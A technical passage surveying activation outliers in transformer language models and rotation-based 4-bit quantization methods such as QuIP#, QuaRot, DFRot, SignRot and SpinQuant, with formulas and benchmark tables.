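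It is less clear how training with Adam produces outliers in only a few coordinates. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models belong to the outlier coordinates, for instance the weights in W_O and W_down that write to them. Adam must have given these weights unusually large updates, but this doesn't explain why those weights received them. Dong and colleagues tracked how outliers developed while training models in a 4-bit format. Up to about step 5,400, spikes drifted from one coordinate to another. Later they settled in a small, fixed set of "hot channels".

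Dong and colleagues also attribute outliers to parts of the architecture. In attention, they point to the softmax, which can give uninformative tokens near-zero weights only if the scores lie far apart. In their run, the largest score before the softmax grew from 4 to 10. In gated MLPs, W_up and W_gate become more alike during training, so the product of their outputs grows roughly with the square of the input. The nonlinearity gives neurons natural axes, and these mechanisms explain why some values inside a block get large, but not why large values in the residual stream line up with its coordinates. There is good evidence that Adam causes that alignment.

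### What outlier dimensions and massive activations do

Two kinds of extreme values occur in the residual stream: outlier dimensions, which are large for most tokens, and massive activations, which are far larger but occur on only a few tokens. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) gives the usual definition of a massive activation as a value with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1000 times the median of the vector. Massive activations sit in specific coordinates and tend to occur on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as periods and line breaks. They appear in nearly every layer's residual stream, but the normalization before each attention block suppresses most of them. Similar spikes appear in the input to W_down, where they do more harm to quantization.

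Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median absolute value over 50,000 text fragments was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. The models each had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions out of 3584 to 5120 coordinates. They had no massive activations in that layer. Most of the outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero often lowered next-token accuracy considerably.

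| Model | Outlier dimensions in the last layer | Accuracy | Accuracy with these set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing equally many random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 different tokens over the test, up from 7,504, and chose common words less often. With only the outlier dimensions left, it predicted 195 different tokens, and predicted "the" more than 15,000 times. Macocco and colleagues conclude that these dimensions implement a simple heuristic of guessing a frequent word. For the words they make more likely, the 36 outlier dimensions add about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates combined,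 but the other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context.

The finding has exceptions. Gemma-9B and OPT-13B barely use their outlier dimensions, and in OPT-13B the contributions of these dimensions to the scores cancel out. Stable-12B lost a lot of accuracy, but afterwards it predicted fewer distinct tokens than before. Macocco and colleagues also found that large weights in the final normalization layer help make these coordinates stand out. Folding those weights into W_U, which happens before any rotation, moves that part of the effect into W_U.

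Researchers usually connect massive activations with attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content. A softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is the natural place because every later token can attend to it. Kaul and colleagues found that it gets the most attention in up to 98% of heads in Llama models. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues at New York University, massive activations keep the vectors of the affected tokens nearly constant from layer to layer, so that they act like extra parameters of the model, while attention sinks work within single heads. The paper attributes their occurring together largely to the pre-norm design.

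Attention sinks and outlier dimensions can each occur without the other. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which allows a head to attend to nothing. The share of cases in which the first token got the most attention dropped from 53% to 2%, but the outlier dimensions stayed. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) that attention sinks still form in models without outliers or massive activations.

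Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call outlier dimensions residual sinks and argue that training depends on the "outlier-driven rescaling" these dimensions produce. With RMSNorm, one coordinate can control the scale of all the others. For example, a vector with 1279 coordinates of size 1 and a last coordinate of 0 has an RMS of about 1. If a block raises the last coordinate to 100, the RMS becomes about 3, and the normalization shrinks the other coordinates to about a third of their former size. But an equally large component along a direction that isn't aligned with any axis would raise the RMS just as much, so even if models need this mechanism, they don't need the outlier to lie along an axis.

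Others doubt that the largest values have any function. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artefact of the optimizer, because the same coordinates are large for every input. *TWEO* (2026) likewise describes extreme outliers as mechanical products of training that do not depend on the data. The ablations of Macocco and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this view for the outlier dimensions of the last layer. The two positions are compatible if the model learns a useful direction and Adam aligns it with a few coordinates.

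### Models trained to have no outliers

If Adam alone caused the outlier dimensions, replacing it should remove them. Muon, an optimizer that several groups have used for large models, allows a test. If the averaged gradient of a weight matrix has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon uses UVᵀ as the step, which sets all singular values to 1. In rotated coordinates, the gradient is UΣVᵀR and the step is UVᵀR, which is the original step rotated. Muon is therefore equivariant to rotations, as Singh also shows.

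Park and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP), uses Muon for most matrices but keeps Adam for the embeddings, where Muon would be slow. It also uses a normalization layer with a single learned scale, and adds learned square matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding to spread out any outliers that Adam creates there. After training, these matrices can be multiplied into the embeddings. The last column of the table is for models with a Hadamard rotation added inside the MLPs at run time.

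| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits | 4 bits, with Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 | 24.8 |
| OSP | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

Training with Muon, but with Adam for the embeddings, hardly reduces the outliers, and even the run without Adam has an excess kurtosis of 361. Excess kurtosis is 66.69 or 703.23 with only one of the two architectural changes, depending on which is used, and reaches zero only with both.

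This complicates the Adam explanation. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues found that a single normalization scale doesn't remove outliers while Adam is in use. Park and colleagues found that Muon doesn't remove them by itself either. Most likely, Adam is sufficient but not necessary to produce outliers, and per-coordinate gains can also single out coordinates. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes a similar point, that the optimizer's contribution in OSP has to be separated from the architecture's.

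The table also shows that kurtosis is a limited guide to quantization. Training with Muon throughout gives much lower kurtosis than using Adam for the embeddings and Muon elsewhere, but worse perplexity at 4 bits. A Hadamard rotation in the MLPs still lowers the OSP model's perplexity from 19.6 to 13.5. That rotation acts on the vectors inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity ties values to individual neurons regardless of the optimizer.

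Park and colleagues then trained an OSP model on a trillion tokens, and it stayed free of outliers. With 4-bit weights and activations it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam, and training took only 2% longer. Ordinary performance at 16 bits doesn't seem to require outlier dimensions. The ablations of Macocco and colleagues would be worth repeating on this model. If it has a direction that favours frequent words, that direction should combine several coordinates, so setting single coordinates to zero would not reveal it.

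Other methods also reduce outliers during training. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* combines the Outlier Protected block, a transformer block without normalization layers, with SOAP, an optimizer that doesn't treat each weight separately. Both changes reduced outliers significantly without slowing convergence, in experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *TWEO* keeps the architecture and adds a penalty to the loss, which lowered the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20. With *TWEO*, 8-bit quantization works even when a whole matrix of activations shares one fixed scale, an approach that outliers had made unusable for language models.

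All of these methods have to be in place during pre-training, because a finished model with outliers keeps them unless someone changes the coordinates. Changing the optimizer afterwards seems to do little. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two and practically equal kurtosis on two.

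## Fixed rotations: incoherence, QuIP# and QuaRot

The simplest remedy for outliers in a trained model is to apply a rotation chosen in advance, usually a Hadamard matrix. Some schemes rotate each weight matrix separately and undo the rotation inside the layer. Others fuse one rotation into the whole network and also rotate some vectors while the model runs. Only the fused rotation changes the residual stream's basis.

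### Incoherence

The idea comes from QuIP, a 2023 method by Jerry Chee and colleagues for storing weights in very few bits. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024), in *QuIP#*, the successor method, restate the central definition. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns is μ-incoherent if

max |W_ij| ≤ μ ‖W‖_F / √(mn)

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Without the μ, the right-hand side is the root mean square of the entries. The smallest μ that satisfies the inequality is therefore the ratio of the largest entry to a typical one. It is 1 if all entries have the same size and √(mn) if only one entry is nonzero. The terminology is confusing, because a matrix counts as incoherent when μ is low, yet Ashkboos and colleagues write in *QuaRot* that a matrix with "high incoherence" is hard to quantize, by which they mean a high μ.

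The same ratio for an activation vector is μ = max|x_i| / RMS(x). Signal engineers call it the crest factor, and Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, organizes the whole family of methods around it. In symmetric 4-bit rounding, the step is the largest value divided by 7, so

step = μ · RMS(x) / 7

A rotation cannot change RMS(x), so it can shrink the step only by lowering μ. The vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4) from the background section has a μ of 1.99, just below the maximum of 2 for four coordinates. Its Hadamard transform, (7.3, 6.1, 7.5, 7.1), has a μ of 1.07, so it rounds with less error.

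If the rounding errors spread evenly over a step, their mean square is step²/12, and the total squared error is about μ²/588 of the vector's energy, the sum of its squared coordinates. An ordinary residual vector mixes many features, and a random rotation gives it coordinates that look like samples from a normal distribution. The largest of 4096 such samples is about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so μ is about 3.8 and the squared error is about 2.5% of the energy. The estimate fails for very large μ, because most coordinates then round to zero and the error in each is as large as the coordinate itself.

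Low μ, which means the energy is spread across the coordinates, is desirable only because all coordinates share one scale and get the same number of bits. Jokar contrasts this with classical signal compression, which can give some coordinates more bits than others. The best transform there concentrates the energy in a few coordinates, as *SliceGPT* does before deleting the rest.

### What the random signs add

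A plain Hadamard matrix spreads a single outlier evenly across all coordinates, but several outliers can add up in the same coordinate. Suppose N coordinates have values of size L on every token and the others are small. After the transform, each outlier contributes L/√d or −L/√d to every coordinate. If all N contributions to a coordinate have the same sign, its size reaches NL/√d. In matrices built up from H2, the first column contains only positive entries, so this happens whenever all the outliers are positive.

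Flipping the signs of the coordinates at random beforehand makes the contributions add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √N · L/√d. Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, turn this into bounds on the square of the largest coordinate that the outliers produce:

fixed signs: N² L² / d

random signs: 2N L² (ln 2d + ln 1/δ) / d, with probability at least 1 − δ

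For d = 4096 and δ = 5%, the second bound is lower than the first when there are more than 24 outlier coordinates. With fewer, the first bound still applies because it allows for the worst possible signs. The last layers that Macocco and colleagues examined had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, so the second bound improves on the first for some models but not for others.

One can also draw several sign patterns and keep the one that works best on sample text. This improves the bound only slightly, by dividing the term ln 1/δ by the number of patterns. Narita and Sato combine this selection with rescaled coordinates and report results competitive with SpinQuant on eight Llama and Mistral models, without training any rotation. Their bounds assume that an outlier coordinate has the same level on every token, so they don't cover massive activations.

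### Rotations that stay inside a layer

QuIP and QuIP# quantize only weights. Take a layer that computes y = xW, and choose two orthogonal matrices, V for the input side and U for the output side. Both methods round and store

W̃ = Vᵀ W U

and the layer then computes

y = ((xV) W̃) Uᵀ

which is xW apart from the rounding error. The rotation needs two sides because Vᵀ alone would spread a single large weight over its own column only. With U as well, the weight spreads over the whole matrix.

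The input side has a second purpose. The rounding procedure aims to keep the expected value of |x(Ŵ − W)|² small, where Ŵ is the rounded matrix, so errors matter more in directions in which the inputs x are large. The matrix H = E[xᵀx] records these directions. (The literature calls it the Hessian.) H is μ-incoherent if no entry of its unit-length eigenvectors exceeds μ/√n, where n is now the number of inputs. In other words, no important direction lies close to a single axis. Tseng and colleagues prove that, for rounding that corrects later weights for earlier errors as GPTQ does, the expected error is at most proportional to

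μ² (tr H^½)² / n

compared with tr H if the blocks of weights are rounded independently. If the inputs fill k of the n directions evenly, the ratio of the two bounds is μ²k/n. Error correction therefore helps most when the inputs occupy few directions, provided that those directions are not aligned with the axes.

QuIP built U and V from smaller random orthogonal matrices. QuIP# uses randomized Hadamard matrices, which reduces the cost of a transform from n√n to n log n and gives a better guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rotated weights have

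μ ≤ 2 ln(4mn/δ)

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and δ = 1%, the bound on μ is 45, compared with a worst case of 4096 before rotation. This bound is loose, because 16.8 million samples from a normal distribution would typically have a μ of about 5.5. Storing the random signs takes less than 0.01 bits per weight. When a width does not factor into known Hadamard sizes, Tseng and colleagues use a Fourier transform with random phases instead, which gives slightly worse perplexity (8.30 against 8.22 for a 2-bit Llama-2-7B).

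The rotation also allows better rounding. Rotated weights look like normal samples, so groups of eight fill a roughly ball-shaped region of eight-dimensional space. Rounding each weight separately covers a cube and wastes codes on the corners. QuIP# rounds eight weights at once to a point from the E8 lattice, which gives the densest packing of balls in eight dimensions. At 2 bits per weight this requires 2¹⁶ points, but the lattice is so symmetric that a table of 256 entries is enough to reconstruct them all.

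A QuIP# layer takes its input and returns its output in the original coordinates, so the residual stream keeps its basis, including its outlier dimensions, and differs from the original only by rounding error. The checkpoint contains scrambled weight matrices, but the stored signs are enough to unscramble them.

Training in 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4) uses Hadamard transforms in a similar way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TetraJet-v2*, apply a randomized Hadamard transform during the backward pass, which computes the gradients. To multiply two matrices A and Bᵀ, they use the identity

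A Bᵀ = (A S H)(B S H)ᵀ

where S contains random signs and H is a block-diagonal matrix made of small Hadamard matrices. They round the two factors on the right before multiplying, and the transform cancels within the product. In the product that yields the gradient of a weight matrix, the sum runs over tokens, so a transform there would mix tokens and leave the coordinates of the model alone. Chen and colleagues' plots of a model with 370 million parameters show outliers in the same channels at successive checkpoints, as one would expect if the axes stay in place. "Trained with Hadamard transforms" thus doesn't mean that a checkpoint has a rotated residual stream.

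### QuaRot, matrix by matrix

Undoing every rotation during inference adds a lot of computation. A transformer layer with a gated MLP has seven weight matrices, so QuIP# needs up to fourteen transforms per layer for each token. QuaRot, by Ashkboos and colleagues, also quantizes activations, so the vector entering each matrix must be free of outliers. It uses the rotation symmetry to apply most of the rotations without extra computation at inference, leaving only one and a half online transforms per layer by the paper's count.

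The table shows what QuaRot stores, in SpinQuant's later notation. That notation has no name for the additional transform that mixes attention heads, so it is labeled M here.

| Original matrix | Stored matrix | Transform at run time |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | W_E R1 | |
| W_Q, W_K | R1ᵀ diag(g) W | R3, on queries and keys after the position encoding |
| W_V | R1ᵀ diag(g) W_V R2 | |
| W_O | Mᵀ R2ᵀ W_O R1 | M, on the concatenated head outputs |
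| W_gate, W_up | R1ᵀ diag(g) W | |
| W_down | R4ᵀ W_down R1 | R4, on the vector inside the MLP |
| W_U | R1ᵀ diag(g) W_U | |

**R1** is a single randomized Hadamard matrix as wide as the residual stream. After gain folding, it removes the outliers from the inputs of five matrices in every layer (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate and W_up) and adds no computation. The other two, W_O and W_down, take their inputs from inside a block, and R1 doesn't rotate those vectors.

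**R2** applies the same small Hadamard matrix to the values within each head. This makes the values in the KV cache and part of the input to W_O easier to round.

R2 spreads large values within a head but not across heads. If one head produces far larger outputs than the rest, its outputs set the quantization step for the whole vector that enters W_O. The transform M addresses this by combining coordinates that have the same position in different heads. For two heads with outputs z₁ and z₂, it returns (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. In a model with 32 heads of width 128, R2 mixes the 128 coordinates within each head and M mixes the 32 coordinates at each position across heads. Together they form a full Hadamard transform of all 4096 coordinates. M has to run online because each head takes its own weighted sum of the values. Mixing the heads beforehand, in W_V, would give the right result only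 if all heads used the same attention weights.

**R3** is a Hadamard matrix as wide as one head. The model applies it after the position encoding, so the KV cache holds rotated keys. Ashkboos and colleagues considered caching keys before the position encoding, but the model would then have to reverse the rotation for every cached key at every step, instead of rotating only the newest key. Rotating keys is worthwhile because they tolerate rounding less well than values. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.75 with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, compared with 8.06 with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values.

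**R4** acts on the vector inside the MLP and is the widest of the transforms. In Llama-2-7B, it combines a Hadamard matrix of size 64 with one of size 172 to cover the vector's 11,008 coordinates.

The "half" transform in the count is presumably M, because R2 does the other half of the same Hadamard transform without adding any run time. The count does not seem to include R3. Ashkboos and colleagues state that the online transforms slow a 4-bit layer by at most 7%, which fits their measurements for matrices the size of W_down. In the same measurements, the transforms slow the layer by as much as 19% for a 5120 by 5120 matrix, the size of W_O in Llama-2-13B, though it is still about two and a half times as fast as at 16 bits.

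Of these transforms, only R1 changes the coordinates of the residual stream. R2, R3, R4 and M cancel before a block writes its result.

### The results of 2024

Because of the symmetry, any orthogonal matrix could serve as R1, so Ashkboos and colleagues also tried a uniformly random one, without changing the online Hadamard transforms. The 4-bit perplexity of Llama-2-7B was then 7.45, compared with 6.10 for the Hadamard version. The difference, which they didn't explain, was smaller for Llama-2-70B, at 4.07 compared with 3.79.

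Llama 3 turned out to be harder to quantize.

| Model | Perplexity at 16 bits | QuaRot, 4 bits | QuaRot, 4 bits, groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 5.93 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 3.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 8.16 | 7.36 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | 6.66 | 5.51 |

Average accuracy on six tasks fell from 77.1% to 76.0% for Llama-2-70B and from 79.9% to 69.2% for Llama-3-70B. The term "outlier-free" in QuaRot's title describes the rotated vectors well for most tokens, but rotation clearly did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at 4 bits.

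Rotation helps less when only the weights are quantized, to very few bits. With 2-bit weights and 16-bit activations, QuaRot combined with GPTQ gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 22.07, while QuIP# without fine-tuning reaches 8.22. The figures come from different context lengths (2048 and 4096 tokens), but that can hardly explain the gap. QuIP# rotates every matrix on both sides and rounds to a lattice, while QuaRot rotates several matrices on one side only and rounds each weight to an evenly spaced grid.

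### Why massive activations are the hard case

Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, investigated why Hadamard matrices do better than random orthogonal ones. They found hardly any difference in rounding error for most tokens. But for the rare tokens with massive activations, random orthogonal matrices increased the error considerably compared with no rotation, while randomized Hadamard matrices reduced it slightly.

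They then left those tokens at 16 bits and rounded everything else as before. Their QuaRot figures differ a little from those of Ashkboos and colleagues.

| Model | Random orthogonal | Randomized Hadamard | Random orthogonal, massive tokens at 16 bits | Randomized Hadamard, massive tokens at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
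| Llama-3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

The gap disappears, even though these tokens often make up less than 0.1% of the text. This is strong evidence because the experiment changes nothing else.

The estimate from the beginning of this section shows why the matrices differ on such tokens. If a vector consists almost entirely of one spike M, a Hadamard matrix turns it into coordinates that are all close to M/√d in size, so μ is near 1 and rounding loses about 0.2% of the energy. The entries of a random orthogonal matrix vary like normal samples, and so do the rotated coordinates. For d = 4096, their μ is about 3.8 and rounding loses about 2.5% of the energy, more than ten times as much. For an ordinary token, every rotated coordinate is a sum of many contributions, so the coordinates look normally distributed with either matrix.

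Even a Hadamard rotation can increase quantization error, however. In *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) recorded the inputs to Llama-2-7B's weight matrices on a 128-token passage and rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. The rotation lowered the output error of most layers, but it raised the error at W_down in the second and second-to-last layers. The inputs to W_down in both layers contain massive activations of more than 1000.

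The rotated values form clusters. Moving the 14 in the small example to the second place gives (0.8, 14, −0.6, 0.4), and H4 takes this vector to

(7.3, −7.1, 7.5, −6.1)

Two coordinates lie near 7, two near −7, and none in between. With a 4-bit grid from −7.5 to 7.5, most of the levels go unused. If a token has several outliers o₁, o₂ and so on, every combination of signs produces its own cluster, and in some coordinates the signs may all agree. Czakó and colleagues give the largest value as roughly

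(|o₁| + |o₂| + …) / √d

plus a small contribution from the other coordinates.

*SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for one such token at W_down in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, where the token has 11,008 coordinates. The steps in the table are calculated from the smallest and largest values in those figures.

| | Before rotation | Randomized Hadamard | Hadamard with aligned signs |
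|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest coordinate | −46.2 | −15.6 | 13.1 |
| Largest coordinate | 1510 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Symmetric 4-bit step | 216 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 4-bit step with a zero-point | 104 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Before rotation, symmetric rounding represents the spike exactly and sets every other coordinate to zero, which loses only 0.15% of the vector's energy. The Hadamard rotation reduces μ from 105 to 1.09, but the rounding error is then about 0.20% of the energy, more than all the coordinates outside the spike originally held. The true loss is probably higher still, because the rotated coordinates average 14.39 in size, almost halfway between the grid levels 13.40 and 15.63.

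By this rough estimate, a Hadamard rotation worsens a vector's rounding only if one spike holds more than about 99.8% of the vector's energy. Gim and colleagues report a median of 99.8% for such tokens in this layer and 98.5% in the second layer of Llama-3-8B, so real models fall on both sides of this threshold. This may also be why Xiang and Zhang saw a slight improvement where Czakó and colleagues saw harm. Xiang and Zhang measured vectors at an MLP's input, not at W_down, and used a different kind of rounding.

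### Weighting the tokens or aligning the signs

*DFRot* adapts R1 to the rare tokens with massive activations. Xiang and Zhang start from a randomized Hadamard matrix and minimize the rounding error on a single sample of text, multiplying the massive-activation vectors by a factor γ so that they count far more. They alternate between rounding the rotated vectors XR1 to get a matrix Q and finding the rotation that brings X closest to Q. The second step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If XᵀQ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ.

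Values of γ between 50 and 200 worked well. With γ = 1, the error on massive tokens could rise, and with very large γ, quantization of ordinary tokens got worse. At W4A4KV4, *DFRot* lowered the perplexity of Llama-3-70B from 6.02 to 5.03 but raised that of Llama-2-70B from 3.92 to 4.02.

R1 can't help at W_down, where the most extreme spikes occur, because W_down's input depends on R4. R4 runs online and has to remain a Hadamard matrix to be fast, so Gim and colleagues change only the signs of its output. A spike M in coordinate c contributes M/√d times the signs in row c of the Hadamard matrix. Flipping the sign of every output coordinate where that row is negative makes all the contributions equal, so the two clusters merge into one. Fusing the same flips into W_down cancels the change.

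The signs alone don't help symmetric rounding, whose step depends only on absolute values. SignRot therefore needs a zero-point, an offset that lets the sixteen levels cover only the range between the smallest and largest coordinates. For the token in the table, the step then falls from 2.08 to 0.17, and the mean squared error falls more than a hundredfold.

The derivation also yields a criterion for when clusters appear. The spike shifts half of the coordinates to M/√d and the other half to −M/√d, and the remaining coordinates add noise with a standard deviation of

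σ = √(sum of the other squared coordinates / d)

Two equally large normal distributions have separate peaks if their centres are more than 2σ apart. This amounts to

M² > sum of the other squared coordinates

so the spike must hold more than half of the vector's energy. The usual definition of a massive activation, with its threshold of 100, selects a different set of tokens. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B it selects about three tokens per sequence of 2048, and only 5% of them split into clusters. In one late layer of Mistral-7B it selects none, while about three tokens per sequence meet the energy criterion.

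In the first layer with massive outliers, typically only one or two tokens per sequence split, but they still affect the predictions. When Gim and colleagues quantized only that layer of Llama-3-8B, aligning the signs reduced the KL divergence from the original predictions by 61%. The reduction was just as large on tokens that do not split, perhaps because many attention heads attend to the affected token. Aligning the signs made no difference in the last layer.

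The effect on the whole model is smaller. When both methods used the same zero-points, SignRot had a perplexity of 6.05 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 6.06 for QuaRot, and 7.88 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 7.94, averaged over ten random seeds. In a single run on Llama-3-70B, SignRot reached 5.88 and QuaRot 6.16. Gim and colleagues report a larger improvement in their main comparison, from 6.60 to 5.88, but much of it comes from the zero-points.

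Czakó and colleagues propose another fix for W_down. They divide the large coordinates by a factor before the rotation and multiply the matching weights by it, which moves part of the spike into the weights. In most layers this gave the lowest error of the transformations they tried. They measured only the error of individual layers in one model, not perplexity.

### Where 4-bit results stand now

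Gim and colleagues compare the main rotation methods, all combined with GPTQ, at 4-bit weights, activations and cache. SpinQuant and DartQuant learn their fused rotations from data.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.47 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 8.16 | 6.60 |
| QuaRot with SignRot | 6.09 | 7.85 | 5.88 |
| SpinQuant | 6.08 | 7.85 | 6.38 |
| DartQuant | 5.97 | 7.49 | 4.93 |
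| DartQuant with SignRot | 5.94 | 7.40 | 4.86 |

The best published figure for Llama-3-70B may be lower. Xiang and Zhang quote a perplexity of 4.01 from the paper on OSTQuant, which learns scales along with rotations. Even at that figure, 4-bit activations raise the model's perplexity by more than a point. The newest model that Gim and colleagues compare is Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel MLPs. QuaRot with SignRot raises its perplexity from 8.70 to 9.79 and lowers its average accuracy from 71.3% to 65.8%.

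Newer hardware may make a network-wide rotation less attractive. Recent NVIDIA chips multiply FP4 numbers directly, in formats that give each small group of values its own scale. Groups have 32 values in MXFP4, whose scales must be powers of two, and 16 in NVFP4, whose scales are finer. An outlier therefore worsens the rounding of at most 31 other values, whereas rotating the full vector spreads it into every group. Jokar reports that with MXFP4, a fixed global rotation severely harms accuracy while a rotation within each group helps, but does not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the global rotation spreads outliers into groups that had none. With NVFP4, the finer scales remove much of the benefit of rotating within a group.

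## Learned rotations: SpinQuant and its successors

QuaRot chooses its rotation of the residual stream at random, while SpinQuant (Liu et al., 2024) optimizes this rotation, which it calls R1. Any orthogonal R1 leaves the full-precision model's output unchanged, so SpinQuant can search for one that makes rounding less harmful.

### Why one rotation rounds better than another

R cancels in the product (XR)(RᵀW), but a quantized model computes

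Q(XR) · Q(RᵀW)

where Q stands for rounding. Rounding works along the coordinate axes, so its error depends on where R puts the large values.

H2 turns the earlier vector (3, 4) into (4.95, −0.71). The largest value rises from 4 to 4.95, so the rounding step gets coarser. A turn of about 8 degrees instead gives (3.54, 3.54), which has the smallest maximum possible for a two-dimensional vector of length 5. But the same R1 applies to every token and every layer, and a rotation that suits one vector may be bad for another. Liu and colleagues see a Hadamard matrix as a sensible choice when nothing is known about the activations, because it turns all axes as far as possible from their old positions. A rotation chosen using recorded activations can do better.

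SpinQuant tested how much the choice of rotation matters by rotating Llama-2-7B in 100 random trials and quantizing weights and activations to 4 bits. Average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks differed by 13 points between the best and worst random orthogonal matrices, and by 6 points between the best and worst randomized Hadamard matrices. A single run with a random rotation is therefore an unreliable basis for comparing methods.

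### The loss and the Cayley update

SpinQuant learns the rotations R1 and R2 by minimizing the quantized network's cross-entropy on a small calibration text, while the model's weights stay frozen. R3 and R4 are applied during inference, so they remain Hadamard matrices.

R1 and R2 affect the loss only through the rounding error. Rounding is a staircase function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. SpinQuant uses a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 when computing gradients.

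An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, and R1 would no longer cancel. Liu and colleagues use the Cayley update, which cannot leave this set. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to R, with one number for each entry, and let α be the learning rate. One step is

Y = ½ (RGᵀ − GRᵀ)

R_new = (I − (α/2) Y)⁻¹ (I + (α/2) Y) R

(Liu and colleagues print Y with the opposite sign, which would make the loss go up.)

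The matrix Y is skew-symmetric (Yᵀ = −Y). Let A = (α/2)Y and C = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Then Cᵀ = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, and because these factors commute, CCᵀ = I. The factor C is therefore a rotation, so R_new is orthogonal whenever R is.

In two dimensions, with

```
Y = [ 0  −1 ]
    [ 1   0 ]
```

and α = 0.2, the update turns R by 11.4 degrees. Simply adding αYR to R would turn it by nearly the same angle but would also lengthen every vector by 2%. After a hundred such steps, vectors would be about seven times too long.

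Liu and colleagues start from randomized Hadamard matrices and optimize them for 100 iterations on 800 samples from WikiText-2, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 1.5 to 0. They replace the matrix inverse with an iterative approximation, which limits each step to about twice the time of an ordinary gradient descent step. They report that optimization takes 25 minutes for Llama-2-7B and 3.5 hours for Llama-2-70B.

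While training the rotation, SpinQuant quantizes only the activations and the cache. GPTQ quantizes the weights afterwards and corrects much of the weight error, so the rotation can be fitted to the activations. Llama-2-7B reached an average accuracy of 64.0% when the weights were kept at 16 bits during rotation training, compared with 60.9% when they were quantized to 4 bits.

### How much learning gains

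With 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache, SpinQuant's main result is a score of 64.0%, which is 2.9 points below the unquantized model's 66.9%. Perplexity rises from 5.5 to 5.9. These figures come from the revised version of the paper, which also covers the Llama 3.2 models.

Even with learned R1 and R2, quantization to 4 bits still needs the online rotations R3 and R4. Without them, accuracy is only 56.0%. With 8-bit activations and an 8-bit cache, accuracy is 65.8% with or without them. A model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations can therefore use only the fused rotations and run in ordinary inference software. On a MacBook, leaving out the online rotations reduced the time per token for Llama-3-8B from 63.9 to 58.9 milliseconds.

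The benefit of learning is clearest with plain rounding to nearest. The table gives averages for Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights, activations and cache.

| Starting matrix | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after learning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal | 48.3 ± 2.7 | 61.5 ± 0.8 | 18.2 | 6.3 |
| Randomized Hadamard | 58.7 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 0.3 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

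Learning the rotation removes the advantage of starting from a Hadamard matrix and most of the variation between runs. In the main configuration, which uses GPTQ, the gain over random Hadamard matrices is smaller. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the score rises from 63.9% to 65.5%.

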